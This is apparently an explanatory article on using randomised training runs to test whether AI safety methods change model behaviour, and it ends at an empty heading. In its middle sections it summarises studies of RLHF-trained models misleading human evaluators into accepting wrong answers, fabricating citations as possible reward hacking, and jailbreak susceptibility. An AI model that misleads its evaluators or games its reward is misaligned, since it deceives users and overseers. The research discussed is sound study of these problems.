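# Randomised training experiments: testing whether a safety method causes a change in a model's behaviour

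## Potential outcomes, random assignment and training runs

A randomised training experiment tests whether a safety method changes how an AI model behaves. A developer trains several variants of a model, randomly chooses which ones get the method, and then compares how the two groups behave. Statisticians developed the design in the twentieth century for plots of farmland and for patients, which differ from one another in more ways than anyone can list. Trained models do too, and even two produced by the same procedure can behave differently. A single well-behaved model is therefore weak evidence that the safety method caused its good behaviour.

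### How a model is made

The models here are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and produce text. How a network processes its input depends on its weights, which are typically billions of numbers. Training adjusts these weights, usually in stages.

In pretraining, the network starts with random weights and processes an enormous collection of text, split into short pieces called tokens. The network predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. A vast number of these adjustments produces a base model. It continues text fluently, but nobody has yet trained it specifically to answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous ones.

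Fine-tuning on examples nudges the model in the same way, but uses a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts, often questions paired with the kind of answer the developer wants. If the set includes refusals to explain how to make a poison, the model becomes more likely to refuse such requests.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of copying examples, a scoring procedure gives each answer a reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a person, a second model, or an automatic check such as whether a piece of code runs. A developer can apply a safety method at any stage of training, for example by filtering the pretraining text, adding examples of honest answers, or subtracting reward for dishonest ones.

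A recipe is everything the developer sets in advance: the starting model, the data, the algorithm and the settings. A training run is one complete execution of a recipe and produces one model. Because pretraining is expensive, a run in a safety experiment often starts from an existing base model and covers only the later stages of training.

Developers save the state of a model at intervals during training, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. Training can resume from a checkpoint after a crash. It can also branch there, with two different runs continuing from identical copies of the checkpoint.

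Training also involves a good deal of chance. The initial weights are random, a shuffle sets the order of the data, and in reinforcement learning the program samples the model's answers. This randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. Reusing a seed reproduces the same shuffle. If only the seed changes, training produces a different model, and the run-to-run variance is how much behaviour differs between such models.

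### Two outcomes for each run, one of them missing

A developer who has fixed the starting checkpoint and seed for a planned training run could carry it out with or without the safety method. The run's two potential outcomes are Y(1), the rate of misbehaviour the finished model would show with the method, and Y(0), the rate it would show without it. The effect of the method on this run is Y(1) − Y(0). If the model would lie in answer to 30% of a set of test questions with the method and 40% without it, the effect is −0.1.

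The safety method is the treatment, meaning the change to the training recipe whose effect the experiment tests. Runs that receive the same treatment form an arm, and the runs in the control arm are trained without the safety method.

The notation goes back to Jerzy Neyman, a Polish statistician who used it in 1923 for field trials of crops. The English translation of his essay is Splawa-Neyman, Dabrowska and Speed (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. Neyman gave every crop variety a "potential yield" on every plot of a field, although each plot would grow only one variety. He then pictured an urn for each variety, containing one ball per plot with the variety's potential yield on that plot written on it. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn removes the balls for that plot from all the others.

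For about half a century, statisticians used potential-outcomes notation only for randomised experiments. Imbens and Rubin (2010), in *Causality*, remark that it was odd for the same statisticians to drop the notation when they analysed observational data. Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, extended the notation to such data. He concluded that researchers should randomise whenever they can, but that carefully controlled data without random assignment are a reasonable and often necessary substitute.

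Nobody can observe both potential outcomes on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His example is a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. The school can find out how she does after that year, but not how she would have done after the same year on the standard programme.

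Two features of the definition matter a lot in practice. First, the treatment has to be something a person could have done differently. Imbens and Rubin contrast "my headache went away because I took an aspirin", where the alternative is clear, with "she has long hair because she is a girl", where it is unclear what action would have made her a boy. "This model is honest because its developer values honesty" has the same problem as the second example. "This model is honest because of the 5,000 honest answers in its fine-tuning data" is better, since the developer could have left them out. Second, as Holland insisted, an effect is always relative to some other cause, so we still need to specify what would have replaced those answers.

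The comparison also holds time fixed. It considers the same unit at the same moment under two conditions, whereas a before-and-after comparison uses two different moments. Imbens and Rubin illustrate the problem with a puzzle by the psychometrician Frederic Lord. A university weighs its students in September and again in June to learn how the dining-hall diet affects their weight. The average weight does not change for men or for women, and one statistician concludes that the diet has no effect. A second compares men and women who started the year at the same weight, finds that the men weigh more in June on average, and concludes that the diet affects the sexes differently. The data cannot show which conclusion is right, because every student ate the diet and nobody knows what any of them would have weighed in June without it.

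One of Holland's two ways around the fundamental problem, the "scientific solution", is to assume that the missing outcome matches that of a seemingly identical unit, as a laboratory does when it carefully prepares two samples and treats one. Training seems well suited to this because a developer can copy a checkpoint exactly, which no doctor can do with a patient, and train one copy with the method and the other without it, using the same seed. If the computation were perfectly repeatable, the developer would observe both potential outcomes of one planned run. In practice, parallel hardware may add numbers in a varying order, and tiny rounding differences can grow until two nominally identical runs diverge. Even a perfect pair would give the effect for only one seed, and the effect may differ for other seeds.

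The "statistical solution" gives up on the single unit and asks about an average. For a population of N runs, the average treatment effect is

ATE = (1/N) × the sum over all runs i of [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)],

which equals the average of all the Y(1)s minus the average of all the Y(0)s. The rewriting looks trivial, but it is what makes the problem tractable. The two averages can come from different runs: some treated runs give information about the first, some untreated runs about the second, and no run has to supply both.

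Holland warned that if the effect varies widely from unit to unit, even a good estimate of the average may be irrelevant to the one unit somebody cares about. A developer about to release a particular model is in that position, because a method that lowers misbehaviour on average could still have raised it in the run that produced that model.

### What a random draw buys

Treating some runs and leaving others alone is not enough to show a method's effect, because how the treated runs were chosen also matters. Imbens and Rubin illustrate this with four imaginary patients. After surgery they would live 7, 5, 5 and 7 more years; on a drug they would live 1, 6, 1 and 8. Surgery is better by two years on average, 6 against 4. Suppose a doctor knows all eight numbers and gives each patient the better treatment. The first and third have surgery and live 7 and 5 years, while the second and fourth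 take the drug and live 6 and 8. The records show an average of 6 years after surgery and 7 on the drug, so the drug looks better. The records are accurate, but the comparison is misleading because the doctor's choices depended on the potential outcomes.

Neyman used urns as a mathematical model and did not propose an actual lottery in the field. Ronald Fisher introduced the physical draw and the argument for it. In *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956), reprinted from his 1935 book *The Design of Experiments*, Fisher considered a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. He proposed giving her eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and having her sort them into the two sets of four. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so a person without this ability would get everything right one time in 70.

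That figure depends on nothing else about the cups revealing which had the milk poured first. If every milk-first cup also had sugar in it, she could sort the cups by sweetness and would have even odds of naming the two groups correctly. Fisher thought the cups could never be made exactly alike in everything but the order of pouring, and that every other experiment has the same problem. The china varies in thickness, the tea gets stronger in the pot, the cups cool, and there are endless other differences. Random assignment makes it unnecessary to identify or remove them all. Suppose the differences are fixed and incline her towards a particular set of four cups. If the experimenter then draws at random which four get the milk first, the probability that the draw matches her set is still exactly one in 70.

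An example with four training runs shows the strength and limits of random assignment. Suppose that without treatment, the models from runs A, B, C and D would misbehave at rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The treatment lowers each rate by 0.1, so the average treatment effect is −0.1. The developer doesn't know the untreated rates or the effect. It treats two of the four runs, measures the finished models without error, and estimates the effect by subtracting the control arm's average rate from the treated arm's. There are six ways to choose the two treated runs.

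| Treated runs | Average rate, treated arm | Average rate, control arm | Estimated effect | Gap between the arms had neither received treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| A and C | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| A and D | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| B and D | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| C and D | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.3 | +0.4 |

The six estimates range from −0.5 to +0.3, and their average is −0.1, the true effect. Neyman proved for his urns that, in general, the expected difference between the observed averages over all possible draws equals the difference between the true averages. Statisticians call an estimate with this property unbiased.

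The last column shows where the errors come from. Holland wrote this as an equation. When the treatment has a constant effect, the observed difference equals that effect plus the difference the two arms would have shown without the treatment. With A and B treated, that is −0.1 plus −0.4. A random draw makes the second term as likely to be +0.4 as −0.4, so the term averages out to zero over repeated draws, although it is still present in any one trial.

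Suppose a developer skips the random draw and gives the method to the two runs that look most promising, A and B. The estimated effect is −0.5, five times the true effect, and every repetition that chooses runs the same way will give the same estimate. A developer who instead gives the method to the runs that seem to need it most, C and D, will find that it appears to make models worse, even though it helps. Adding more runs shrinks the error from a random draw, but it doesn't remove the bias in either developer's estimate.

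Still, unbiased is a modest virtue in a trial of four runs. Two of the six possible draws give an estimate with the wrong sign, and only two give the right answer. Neyman had a formula for this scatter as well, and it fits the example. For m plots with K of them in each arm, the variance of the estimate in Splawa-Neyman and colleagues comes to

(m − K) / (K(m − 1)) × (σ₁² + σ₀²) + 2rσ₁σ₀ / (m − 1),

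where σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the treated and untreated potential outcomes over all the plots, and r is the correlation between the two potential outcomes of the same plot. Here m is 4, K is 2, both variances are 0.05 and r is 1, because the treatment shifts every run by the same amount. The variance comes to about 0.067 and the standard deviation to about 0.26, more than twice the size of the effect the developer is looking for. In a real experiment r is unknowable, since no plot ever shows both of its yields. Neyman's advice was to set it to 1, which can overstate the uncertainty but will not understate it.

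Fisher pointed out that even six cups are useless to an experimenter who disregards any result that chance would produce as often as one time in 20, because a perfect score has exactly that probability. Four runs are also too few by this standard. With two of the four runs treated, there are only six possible draws. The strongest possible result is that both treated models behave better than both untreated ones, and this would happen one time in six if the treatment did nothing.

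### Three assumptions

The arithmetic above leans on three conditions, and trained models can violate each of them.

Exchangeability means that the arms would have had the same expected outcomes if both had received the same treatment. A team violates it by giving a new honesty penalty to the checkpoints that already lie least and using the rest as controls. Holland's nearest term is independence, which means that the assignment is statistically independent of the potential outcomes. A properly conducted random draw makes independence plausible. Because exchangeability concerns expected outcomes, the lopsided split into A and B against C and D does not violate it if a fair draw produced the split.

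The second condition is no interference, meaning that one run's treatment does not change another run's outcome. It fails if answers written by a treated model end up in the training data of an untreated one. Farm researchers had this problem when fertiliser leached from one plot into the next, so they left unfertilised strips called guard rows between plots. Imbens and Rubin mention a case that is harder to fix, from early trials of AIDS drugs, in which patients shared their pills so that fewer of them would get only a placebo. Sometimes using a larger unit solves the problem, such as a whole classroom instead of a pupil. A developer could likewise count a cluster of runs that exchange data as one unit. Sharing a base model across all the runs causes a separate problem, because every run inherits that model's peculiarities even though no run affects another.

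The third condition is that the treatment has only one version. Imbens and Rubin imagine two aspirin tablets, one fresh and one so old that it has lost its strength. Both are called aspirin, so "the effect of aspirin" has no single value. The same problem arises when two runs both count as "honesty training" but one used an earlier and much smaller set of examples. Imbens and Rubin call this condition, together with the absence of interference, the "stable unit treatment value assumption". They stress that support for it has to come from knowledge of the subject, because the observed outcomes do not establish it.

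When several versions are unavoidable, they suggest redefining the treatment, for instance as a tablet picked at random from the two kinds. The same works for training data. If the dataset for each treated run is drawn at random, the treatment becomes "honesty training with a randomly drawn dataset". Its effect is well defined, but it is an average over the datasets, and a single dataset may produce all of it.

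## What comparing a safety-trained model with its base model can show

Most evidence about safety training comes from studies without random assignment. A researcher gives a released model and its base model the same test, and attributes the difference to the safety training. If the developer has also published checkpoints from the stages in between, the researcher can test those to see where the behaviour changed. This costs little because the developer has already paid for the training. But it requires a published base model, and companies that only sell access to a finished model generally don't publish one.

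A before-and-after comparison is more reliable for a model than for a patient. A patient may get better without the drug, so her condition before treatment is a poor guide to how she would have fared untreated. A base model doesn't change unless someone trains it, so its behaviour supplies the missing potential outcome, which is how the model would behave without any of the later training. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of all that training, of which safety training is only a part. To learn the effect of the safety method alone, we would have to compare the released model with one that had all the same training except the safety method, and that model usually doesn't exist.

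### What else changes

Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training", and much of it has little to do with safety. Instruction tuning, for example, fine-tunes a model to do what the user asks. A base model has not had this training, so if it is given a request for a poison recipe, it may continue with more questions of the same kind, as if completing a list. A grader would find no recipe and mark the answer safe.

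Suppose the base model gives dangerous help on 30% of requests for it, instruction tuning alone would raise this to 80%, and adding the safety method brings it down to 10%. The before-and-after comparison shows a fall of 20 percentage points, although the safety method lowered the rate by 70. The comparison can also overstate the method's effect. If instruction tuning alone would have lowered the rate to 10%, the comparison would show the same 20-point fall even though the safety method did nothing.

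Post-training also teaches a chat format, in which special markers separate the user's messages from the model's. Base models don't reliably follow this format, so using it for both models puts the base model at a disadvantage. If researchers instead write a different prompt for each model, the prompts could cause some of the difference in behaviour.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, avoided both problems by giving the models no instructions. They compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, at two sizes (70 billion and 405 billion weights). Each model received only the first 60 values of a simulated epidemic, as a string of numbers to continue. Infections grew exponentially during those 60 steps and later fell, after a public-health intervention. At the longest horizon, 210 steps ahead, the instruct model's forecast error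 was more than ten times the base model's on 41% of the epidemics at the smaller size and 63% at the larger. This never happened at either size on control series that grew linearly and did not crash, so a general loss of skill with numbers does not explain the result.

The comparison cannot show which part of the training did the damage. As Merrill and colleagues explain, it bundles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with instruction tuning, safety filtering and work on the output format, and Meta has not released the checkpoints in between. They therefore use the term "post-training" in the main text, but their tables label the same difference "RLHF", so a reader who goes straight to the tables will infer a much narrower cause than the design supports. The prompting fix also limits the result to continuing strings of numbers, which may not carry over to the structured forecasts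 in the rest of the study. The significance tests compare 100 series per condition, which tells us a lot about these four models, but each condition has only one model.

Answer length can change too, and a longer answer has more room for mistakes. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put the same questions to post-trained models in several ways. An estimated 34% of answers to the plain questions contained at least one fabricated citation. When the prompt asked for a long, thorough answer but didn't mention citations, this rose to 45%, with no change to any model's weights.

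Finally, a released model may misbehave less than its base model only because the developer chose the best of several runs. Suppose that the base model's misbehaviour rate is 0.5 and that the safety method has no effect on the four runs A to D from the earlier example, so their rates stay at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the developer tests all four and releases A, the released model's rate is 0.3 lower than the base model's, entirely because of that choice. Outsiders usually cannot tell how many runs the developer chose from.

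### Following a behaviour through the stages

Intermediate checkpoints help narrow down which stage of training changed a behaviour. Naboulsi used them to test whether models invent citations because their training rewarded answers that look well sourced. He registered his hypotheses and analysis before questioning any model. The 900 questions covered US case law, scientific literature and medicine, and the twelve checkpoints came from three model families. Each family had a base model, a checkpoint after fine-tuning on examples, a checkpoint after direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the final release. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

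On questions about real but little-cited works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final releases. Naboulsi doesn't conclude from this comparison that the reward caused the rise, and his data give several reasons for caution.

The starting figure is low partly because the base model rarely gave the citations it was asked for, and an answer without citations counts as free of fabrication. The base version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave a citation in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the final release.

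The timing also fits poorly with the reward hypothesis, because most of the increase came before any preference training. The odds of a fabricated citation were about 10 times the base model's level after fine-tuning on examples and 17 times after DPO, and they did not rise further in the final release.

Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest for little-cited works, but it was not detectably steeper for them than for famous ones. With twelve checkpoints, he had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he had registered. Adding three more checkpoints raised that chance to 83%, and the predicted pattern still did not appear.

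Instruction-following could explain much of this. A model that has learned to do what the prompt asks, but cannot look anything up, will produce fake citations when asked for citations, even if no reward favoured fakes. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking, meaning scoring high on a flawed measure of quality at the expense of quality itself, is possible but unproven, and that proving it would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

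One of the three extra checkpoints, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, raised another problem. It fabricated citations in 47.8% of its answers to plain questions and in 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. The other three base models had rates of 7.2% or less when asked for citations. With the new checkpoints included, the headline rise was from 8.1% to 44.8%, instead of from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi does not know why this base model behaves like a post-trained one. The term "base" refers to a model's place in a developer's pipeline and guarantees little about its behaviour.

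Safety scores move in the opposite direction but raise the same difficulty. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Latif, Dailey and colleagues tested twelve 7-billion-weight checkpoints of OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo 2. The pipeline starts from one base model and splits into an Instruct branch and a Think branch. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave each checkpoint harmful requests from two collections, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and used another language model to judge whether each final answer was unsafe.

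| OLMo 3 checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after fine-tuning on examples | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after fine-tuning on examples | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The intermediate checkpoints show that fine-tuning on examples had already brought the Instruct branch's rate of unsafe answers below its final level, so the improvement there didn't come from the last stage, reinforcement learning. Somebody with only the base and final models couldn't see this and might credit reinforcement learning for the large improvement. DPO raised the rate after fine-tuning in both branches, but this doesn't show that DPO is bad for safety in general. Only 3.0% of the Instruct branch's SORRY-Bench answers were unsafe when DPO began, so there was almost no room for improvement.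 DPO might have helped if it had been applied directly to the base model.

The Think branch ended up less safe than the Instruct branch, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. Latif and colleagues do not attribute this gap to reasoning, because the branches also differ in their training data and objectives.

In both studies, the strongest causal evidence is about something the researchers could change without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues turned the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models on and off, and unsafe answers from the 1.7-billion-weight model went from 31.7% to 40.8%. When Naboulsi asked post-trained models for citations, their estimated fabrication rate went from 34% to 74%. These are effects of a setting and a prompt, and how training gave the models those tendencies is still unknown.

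### The dispute over misleading humans

In RLHF, people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this can teach a model to persuade people that wrong answers are right. Earlier studies had produced misleading models on purpose, but Wen and colleagues wrote that in their study the behaviour "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices".

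"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" compared models before and after RLHF on programming problems and on questions about long passages of text. The passage experiments used two reward models, one built for the task and a general one trained on preferences from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare chatbots. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage and ten to judge a program. Correctness barely improved after RLHF, but the evaluators accepted wrong answers much more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward model, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming.

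Wen and colleagues assigned problems to human evaluators at random, never showed anyone the same problem twice, and hid which model had written each answer. These precautions guard against bias when comparing the two sets of answers, but they don't help determine which feature of the training made the answers different.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ran the original code for the passage questions with the general reward model, intending to build on the result. They found the same pattern, in which reward rose during training and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The checkpoint from which RLHF started already answered "B" in 88.5% of cases.

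A likely explanation was in the code, which cut each passage off after 482 tokens, although the average passage has about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86–88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the trained model's argument, without any of the passage. So the model in training usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise one and had little to reward except a persuasive tone.

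In their corrected rerun, Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which could take in the longer text, and also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

That correction made three changes at once, and Chandna and colleagues tested the effect of reversing one of them. They went back to the shortened passages and again withheld the passage from the reward model, but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain in the corrected run probably came from access to the text. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text was not enough by itself to reproduce the original pattern. The older model or the older prompts must have contributed, unless the difference was luck. Each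 run took eight high-end processors about three days, and the team could not afford the further runs needed to separate these explanations.

Their challenge also covers less than their title suggests. They did not repeat the human evaluations, the task-specific version or the programming task. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, which is a milder fault.

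Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They argued that real evaluators have no time to read long documents, and that the human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions the restriction. The second complaint is slightly overstated, because a table in the paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs and the passage is not among them, though the main text gives little sign of this. Wen and colleagues still describe the misleading behaviour as unintended.

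If we accept their defence completely, the treatment is "RLHF with a judge that cannot see the evidence", and the increase in misleading answers may well be a real effect of it. The paper's title attributes the increase to RLHF. An experiment in the same appendix comes closer to a controlled comparison. Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for being correct, and these models misled evaluators far less. This is decent evidence that the reward mattered and that reinforcement learning alone did not cause the increase. It cannot separate the effect of human-like preferences from that of the missing text, though, because a reward based on the answer key has neither fault. Separating them would take a matched control, with the same kind of reward model and the passage restored.

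### What the comparison does answer

The comparison is still useful for deciding which model to release. Someone choosing between the base and final versions of OLMo 3 needs to know which gives fewer unsafe answers, and the table shows that for these two sets of requests. They don't need to know which part of the training caused the difference. It also doesn't matter that another run of the same recipe might have turned out worse, since users get this model.

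The comparison can also count against a causal explanation, which takes less evidence than confirming one. A training stage cannot have caused a change that was already present when the stage began. Naboulsi's checkpoints show, without a control arm, that most of the rise in fabricated citations happened before DPO began and so was not caused by it.

Sometimes a difference is so large and specific that a before-and-after comparison is enough to show that the safety training caused it. Suppose a developer adds training examples that teach a model to give the number of a newly opened crisis line whenever a user mentions suicide. The base model gives the number in none of 1,000 test conversations, and the trained model gives it in 950. If the number appears nowhere else in the training data, the change can't be explained by instruction tuning, the chat format or a lucky seed, so a randomised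 trial would add very little.

The fall in unsafe answers from 39.0% to 3.9% in OLMo 3 is large, but its size alone does not show that safety training caused it, because many parts of post-training can affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. Latif and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 checkpoints whose developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model with other goals. The checkpoint trained for instruction following gave unsafe answers to 10.3% of the SORRY-Bench requests, which is most of the way from 39.0% down to 3.9%. The rate for the checkpoint labelled "General" rose to 55.7%.

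## Defining the treatment, the control and the population of runs

Before training anything, whoever runs a trial has to decide which difference it should estimate. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give a definition made for training experiments. They write ψ for a recipe, a for a change to it, ∅ for no change, and y for the outcome of interest. The recipe-specific treatment effect is

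τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ].

In words, this is the average outcome the recipe would produce with the change, minus the average outcome without it. E stands for an average over chance variation, and the upright bar means "given". According to König and colleagues, the ideal experiment trains many models with the change and many without it, and compares the two averages.

The ψ after the bar matters because the same change can have very different effects on different recipes. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a rulebook called the Charter or by picking the cheapest crew. The treatment was midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter. The control model got a matching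 amount of unrelated text. Both models then learned from 8,192 example assignments, and Baines and colleagues tested them on cases where the Charter's crew was not the cheapest. They did this with several sets of examples. Most sets were largely ambiguous, meaning that in most of their examples the Charter's crew was also the cheapest.

| Fine-tuning examples | Chose the Charter's crew, Charter documents | Chose the Charter's crew, unrelated text | Effect of the documents |
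|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 90% | 37% | +53 points |
| 2% favour the Charter, the rest ambiguous | 92% | 77% | +15 points |
| 2% favour the cheapest crew, the rest ambiguous | 13% | 5% | +8 points |
| All favour the Charter | 98% | 98% | 0 |

Every row uses the same documents and the same base model (GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights), yet the effect ranges from 53 points to zero. The average over the four rows is 19 points, which is not close to the effect in the first row or the last. Most of these figures come from a single training run, so a repeat could shift them. Still, we can't say whether midtraining on the Charter works without specifying the rest of the training recipe.

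A developer who wants to test the effect of adding honest answers to the pretraining text may fine-tune a finished model on them instead, because pretraining is expensive. König and colleagues call this a proxy treatment and warn that the developer may then measure the wrong effect. They give an example from privacy research, where fine-tuning for several passes over private data makes a model memorise more of it than a single pass in pretraining would.

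### One model or the recipe behind it

If a model refuses 96% of dangerous requests in a test, testing it on more requests will give a more precise estimate for that model. But the claim that a safety method makes models refuse more is about a procedure. If only one model has been trained with the method, no number of extra test requests will show whether the next one would behave the same way.

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a finished model, which it calls an "artifact", from the procedure that produced it. Thousands of papers had examined BERT, an early language model, often through a single published checkpoint. To let others study the procedure, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained and released 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their initial weights and the order of their data. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*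 (2024) similarly recommends that researchers evaluating a method, instead of a particular system, train several systems with different seeds and report the range of results.

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that the jailbreak that works best on one model is usually not the best on another with the same pretraining data and safety training but a different pretraining seed. A tester who finds one model's worst weakness may therefore have learned little about the training recipe.

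A claim about a training procedure is a claim about a population of runs, so the developer has to say which runs belong to it. König and colleagues count the seed as part of the recipe. Taken literally, this means their effect is specific to one seed and averages only over uncontrolled variation, such as rounding differences in the hardware. Few people want to know a safety method's effect under one particular seed, so it is usually more useful to fix everything else and average over seeds.

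If every run starts from the same base model and uses the same 5,000 honest answers, the trial estimates the effect of those answers on that model, however many seeds it covers. A developer could widen the population by also resampling the training data or including several base models. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* suggests resampling because some methods are more sensitive than others to mislabelled examples. A wider population supports a more general claim, but its runs usually vary more, so the trial needs more of them.

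### What the control runs get instead

Holland pointed out that an effect is always relative to some other cause, so the experimenter has to choose what to compare the treatment with. The easiest control is no extra training, which usually means keeping a copy of the original model. The measured difference then includes everything the extra training did, as it does in a comparison with a base model. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports that even benign fine-tuning data can weaken a model's refusals.

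Suppose a model gives dangerous help on 10% of requests for it. Fine-tuning on 5,000 questions about cooking raises this to 18%, and fine-tuning on 5,000 safety examples raises it to 12%. The safety examples increase dangerous help by 2 percentage points if the control is the untouched model, but reduce it by 6 points if the control is the model trained on cooking questions. A developer deciding whether to add a training stage at all needs the first comparison, while one who has to fine-tune the model anyway and is deciding what to put in the data needs the second.

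The cooking questions are a matched control, which gets the same amount and form of training without the component being tested. Baines and colleagues used one when they gave their control model unrelated documents. If the safety examples are conversations, the neutral examples should be too. Otherwise the comparison will mix the effect of the content with the effect of training on conversations.

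A control trained on neutral data isolates the effect of the safety data's content as a whole. To find out which part of the content matters, the control should keep the safety data but remove one ingredient. The Charter has seven clauses, and in one experiment Baines and colleagues fine-tuned on examples that demonstrated only five of them. They then tested the other two, which had appeared only in the midtraining documents. Midtraining on these documents rather than on unrelated text raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed the two clauses from 19% to 53%. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google, the rate rose from 26% to 37%.

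Those documents included demonstrations of the two clauses in use. Baines and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with the same number of tokens of description and trained again. The gain shrank in both models, so the demonstrations had caused part of the gain. Deleting them without replacement would also have made the corpus smaller, so a smaller gain would have been harder to interpret.

### An update of equal size in random places

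Some safety methods change only particular weights, so their control has to change the same number of weights elsewhere. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched three models for a "refusal circuit", a set of neurons that could produce refusals on its own and made up less than 1% of the model. They then fine-tuned only the weights of those neurons in each model, using examples of refusals. The control runs changed the same number of neurons, chosen at random.

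The outcome was the attack success rate, the share of 159 harmful requests that got a harmful answer. For Llama-3-8B, the rate was 50.31% before any of this training. It averaged 20.28% over four runs that trained randomly chosen neurons on refusals, and 5.48% over four circuit runs. Training random neurons therefore lowered the rate by 30 points, and only the further 15-point drop in the circuit runs is evidence that the location matters. Without the random runs, a reader might credit the circuit with the full 45-point drop.

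Location did not always matter when Yu and colleagues also tried DPO. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it brought the rate to 0% with both the circuit and the random neurons, which left no room for the circuit to do better. The control also matches only the number of neurons, so the training may have moved the circuit's weights further than those of the random neurons.

Yu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 11.48 to 18.55 points for the difference on Llama. They computed it by resampling the 159 requests, so it covers how the result might change with other requests to the same eight models, but not how it might change if they trained eight new ones. We can get a rough interval for the variation between training runs from the spread among the eight, treating the runs as independent.

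| Model | Advantage of the circuit | 95% interval over prompts | Rough 95% interval over runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8 points | 11.5 to 18.6 | 6 to 24 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.5 points | 4.7 to 12.4 | 0 to 17 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 points | 3.8 to 10.9 | −3 to 18 |

The Llama result still holds, the Qwen result is borderline, and the Mistral result could easily be due to chance. In 2021, Sellam and colleagues proposed addressing this problem by resampling the trained models as well as the test items. This procedure would still work poorly with four runs in each arm.

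There is more evidence for Llama. Yu and colleagues report 18 random-update runs. The lowest attack success rate among these was 11.32%, whereas the highest among the four circuit runs was 8.81%. If location made no difference, the circuit runs would have the four lowest rates of the 22 with probability 1 in 7,315.

The arms may have differed in more than location. Yu and colleagues' appendix gives a batch size (the number of examples used for each weight update) of 4 for fine-tuning in general, but 16 for "the Llama circuit-SFT run", which also used a checkpoint from after its progress had levelled off. If the random runs used the general settings, the arms differed in location, batch size and choice of checkpoint, and the 15 points reflect the combined effect of all three.

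The population of runs is also narrow. The four runs in each arm differ only in the training seed, so they appear to share a single circuit for each model. But when Yu and colleagues repeated the circuit search at one checkpoint, the circuits they found overlapped by only 26% on average. A different circuit might have worked better or worse, and these runs cannot measure how much the choice of circuit matters.

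### The arms of "Teaching Claude Why"

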